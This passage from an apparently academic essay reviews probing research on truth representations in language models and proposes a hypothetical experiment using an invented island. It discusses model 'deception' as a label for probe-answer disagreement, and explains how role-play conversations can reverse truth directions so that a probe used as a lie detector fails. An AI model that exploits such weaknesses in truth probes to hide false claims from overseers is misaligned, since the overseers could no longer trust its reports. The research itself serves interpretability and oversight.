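On CREAK, the model's answers were no better than guesses, although its activations contained useful information. But the probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model had not been trained on any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it did better than the probe on SciQ and CREAK but slightly worse on BoolQ.

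They sorted the disagreements by confidence. In what they call confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "deception", a term they use without implying intent, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there.

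None of these categories is a clear case of a false inner state. If the probe reads the model correctly, then in "deception" the state is true and the error arises later. In confabulation, the network may have no settled state. If a false state drove the output, the probe and the answer would normally both be wrong. Liu and colleagues count that as agreement, so a researcher looking for misrepresentation would have to start with the cases of agreement, which a study of disagreements leaves out.

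### Statements that are neither true nor false

A direction that means *true* should also handle statements that are neither true nor false in a sensible way. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested sixteen models on statements about cities, medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, they used claims from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and claims with invented names that could not have been in any model's training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

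They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one of the other groups to the "true" side, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its judgements changed. As a control, they did the same with random numbers that resembled activations. The table gives the rounded percentage of judgements that changed.

| Group moved to the "true" side | Cities | Medicines | Definitions |
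|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with invented names | 5 | 12 | 41 |
| Claims from fiction | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Random numbers | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Dies and colleagues conclude that the models separate truth from falsehood in a coherent but sometimes brittle way, and that unfamiliar claims expose the brittleness. However, the experiment changed the probe's labels and left the models unchanged, so it moved the line a researcher would draw without making any state true or false. A probe has to turn a long way to include the claims with invented names because they lie close to the ordinary ones. For cities, on the study's distance measure, false statements were 0.40 from true ones, claims with invented names 0.58, and claims from fiction 2.28.

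Models' activations for fictional claims about cities, such as "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific", are far from those for both true and false statements about real cities. Spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because among the fictional claims on three subjects, those about cities had the most ordinary letter patterns but the most distant activations. The models therefore seem to distinguish kinds of claim. This could help a model keep fiction apart from fact, but it would be just as useful for predicting the next words in a cartoon script.

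### Truth directions that reverse

A conversation can change the activations themselves. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes–no questions, put each one to the model with "Yes" and then with "No" already filled in as its answer, and recorded the activation at the answer. A probe learned to give factual answers higher scores than non-factual ones. For a set of questions, they calculated

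margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", a score of 3 for "No" and −2 for "Yes" adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the direction ranks the answers in the wrong order.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day, and two questions then receive reversed answers. After these exchanges, the margin for basic science questions became negative. The game is no evidence that sound travels through space, so the direction had probably been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, with the same factual labels for both, so that the direction had to work whether or not the game was being played.

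They then gave the model two ready-made conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The new direction still separated right from wrong answers on general science, but its margin became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

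The reversal could be interpreted in three ways, which make different predictions. The state might mean *true*, and the conversation might have made it false. It might mean *true according to the character now speaking*, in which case it was right about the character. Or the direction might never have meant *true*, even within a role, and might only reflect which answer fits the conversation.

| Reading | Two characters disagree | A new game asks for wrong answers | The user ends the role-play and asks for the facts |
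|---|---|---|---|
| False about the world | Reversed for both characters | No change | Still reversed |
| Right about the character | Changes with the speaker | No change | Returns to normal |
| Tracks the fitting answer | Changes with the speaker | Reverses | Returns to normal |

Lampinen and colleagues ran a version of the two-character test with a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, it also moved partway back after an added exchange in which the model seemed to criticise what it had said before. Both results are evidence against a lasting false state about the world. The changes were much weaker when the model had only written a science-fiction story at the user's request. The questions came after the story and outside it, so this result fits the reading that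 the direction follows the current speaker. They conclude that the model is playing a role, and that its knowledge hasn't fundamentally changed.

A new game would be the best way to decide between the other two readings, because the second probe has already been trained not to respond to opposite day. A researcher could ask the model to supply the wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz. The character writing the quiz doesn't believe the wrong options, so a direction that tracked the character's opinions should still score the right ones higher. If it scored the wrong ones higher, the training on opposite day would have fitted the probe to that one game without finding a direction for truth.

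These results come from a small number of conversations, and they vary with model size. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Because the researchers read the activations after the answer was in place, they can't show that the direction helped produce it. In separate experiments, they pushed the activations before the answer, and the same push sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

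The results are already a practical problem for anyone using a probe as a lie detector. A probe fitted to short, isolated questions could classify a chatbot's claims about chakras as true, because in that conversation the model's representations of them fall on the side that the probe associates with truth.

### An experiment to separate the standards

To find out whether a state has to fit the facts or the text, we need cases where the two differ and where we know which one training rewarded. Such cases are hard to identify in real text because writers are right about most things and nobody has a full list of their mistakes. A researcher could avoid this problem by inventing a world.

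In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains a small language model on texts about an island with 2,000 villages, each on the north or south coast. The texts are reports by a surveyor who always names the right coast, pamphlets by a writer who always names the wrong one, and ferry timetables from which a reader could work out where a village is. For 200 of the villages, the training text includes only the timetables. The model then has to complete a sentence about one of these villages, first in a surveyor's report and then in a pamphlet.

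Suppose the village is in the north, so that the correct continuation of the pamphlet is "south". The researcher trains a probe for *north* on the surveyor's reports and applies it to the pamphlet just before the final word. If the probe outputs "north", the model would have computed the real location and reversed it in a later layer. To check, the researcher sets the state to *south*. If the pamphlet now continues with "north" and the report with "south", the later layers use the state as information about the village, whichever writer the model is imitating.

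In that case, the state could be false about the island even though training rewarded only text. If the model misread a timetable and its state was *south* for a northern village, it would continue the pamphlet with "north", the wrong word. Correcting the state would make the model write "south" instead. This would support Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pre-training, since the model would predict even a false text better by getting the facts right.

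The probe might instead read "south" in the pamphlet. The state would then follow what the writer is about to say, and its content would depend on what training had rewarded. The researcher could test this by further training two copies of the model on pamphlets, rewarding one for giving the pamphleteer's word and the other for giving the village's real coast. If the state still reads "south" for a northern village in both copies, changing it to "north" should make the first copy's answer worse and the second copy's better. On a historical theory, the state would be accurate in the first copy, because training had rewarded that copy for matching the text, but it would be an error in the second, provided that the further training had selected the state for tracking the coast.

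A third copy could learn from raters who are wrong about which coast 50 villages are on. The researcher would then test it on other villages that the same raters get wrong, for example because they all misread one ferry company's timetable. If the model's state matched the correct reading of the timetable, it would be tracking the coast despite the raters' errors. If it repeated their misreading, it would be better described as tracking *what raters will accept*, which it would get right even when it was wrong about the village.

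The pamphleteer is a useful example because he is so consistently wrong that a model can predict what he writes from the facts. Real flat-earthers aren't like that, and a model could continue one of their pamphlets by memorising the few things they always say, without representing the Earth's shape. For existing models, a researcher could start with popular misconceptions and compare a pre-trained model with the chatbot made from it. If correcting a state made the pre-trained model worse at predicting what people write but made the chatbot better at answering questions, the same kind of state would have a different standard of success before and after the later training.
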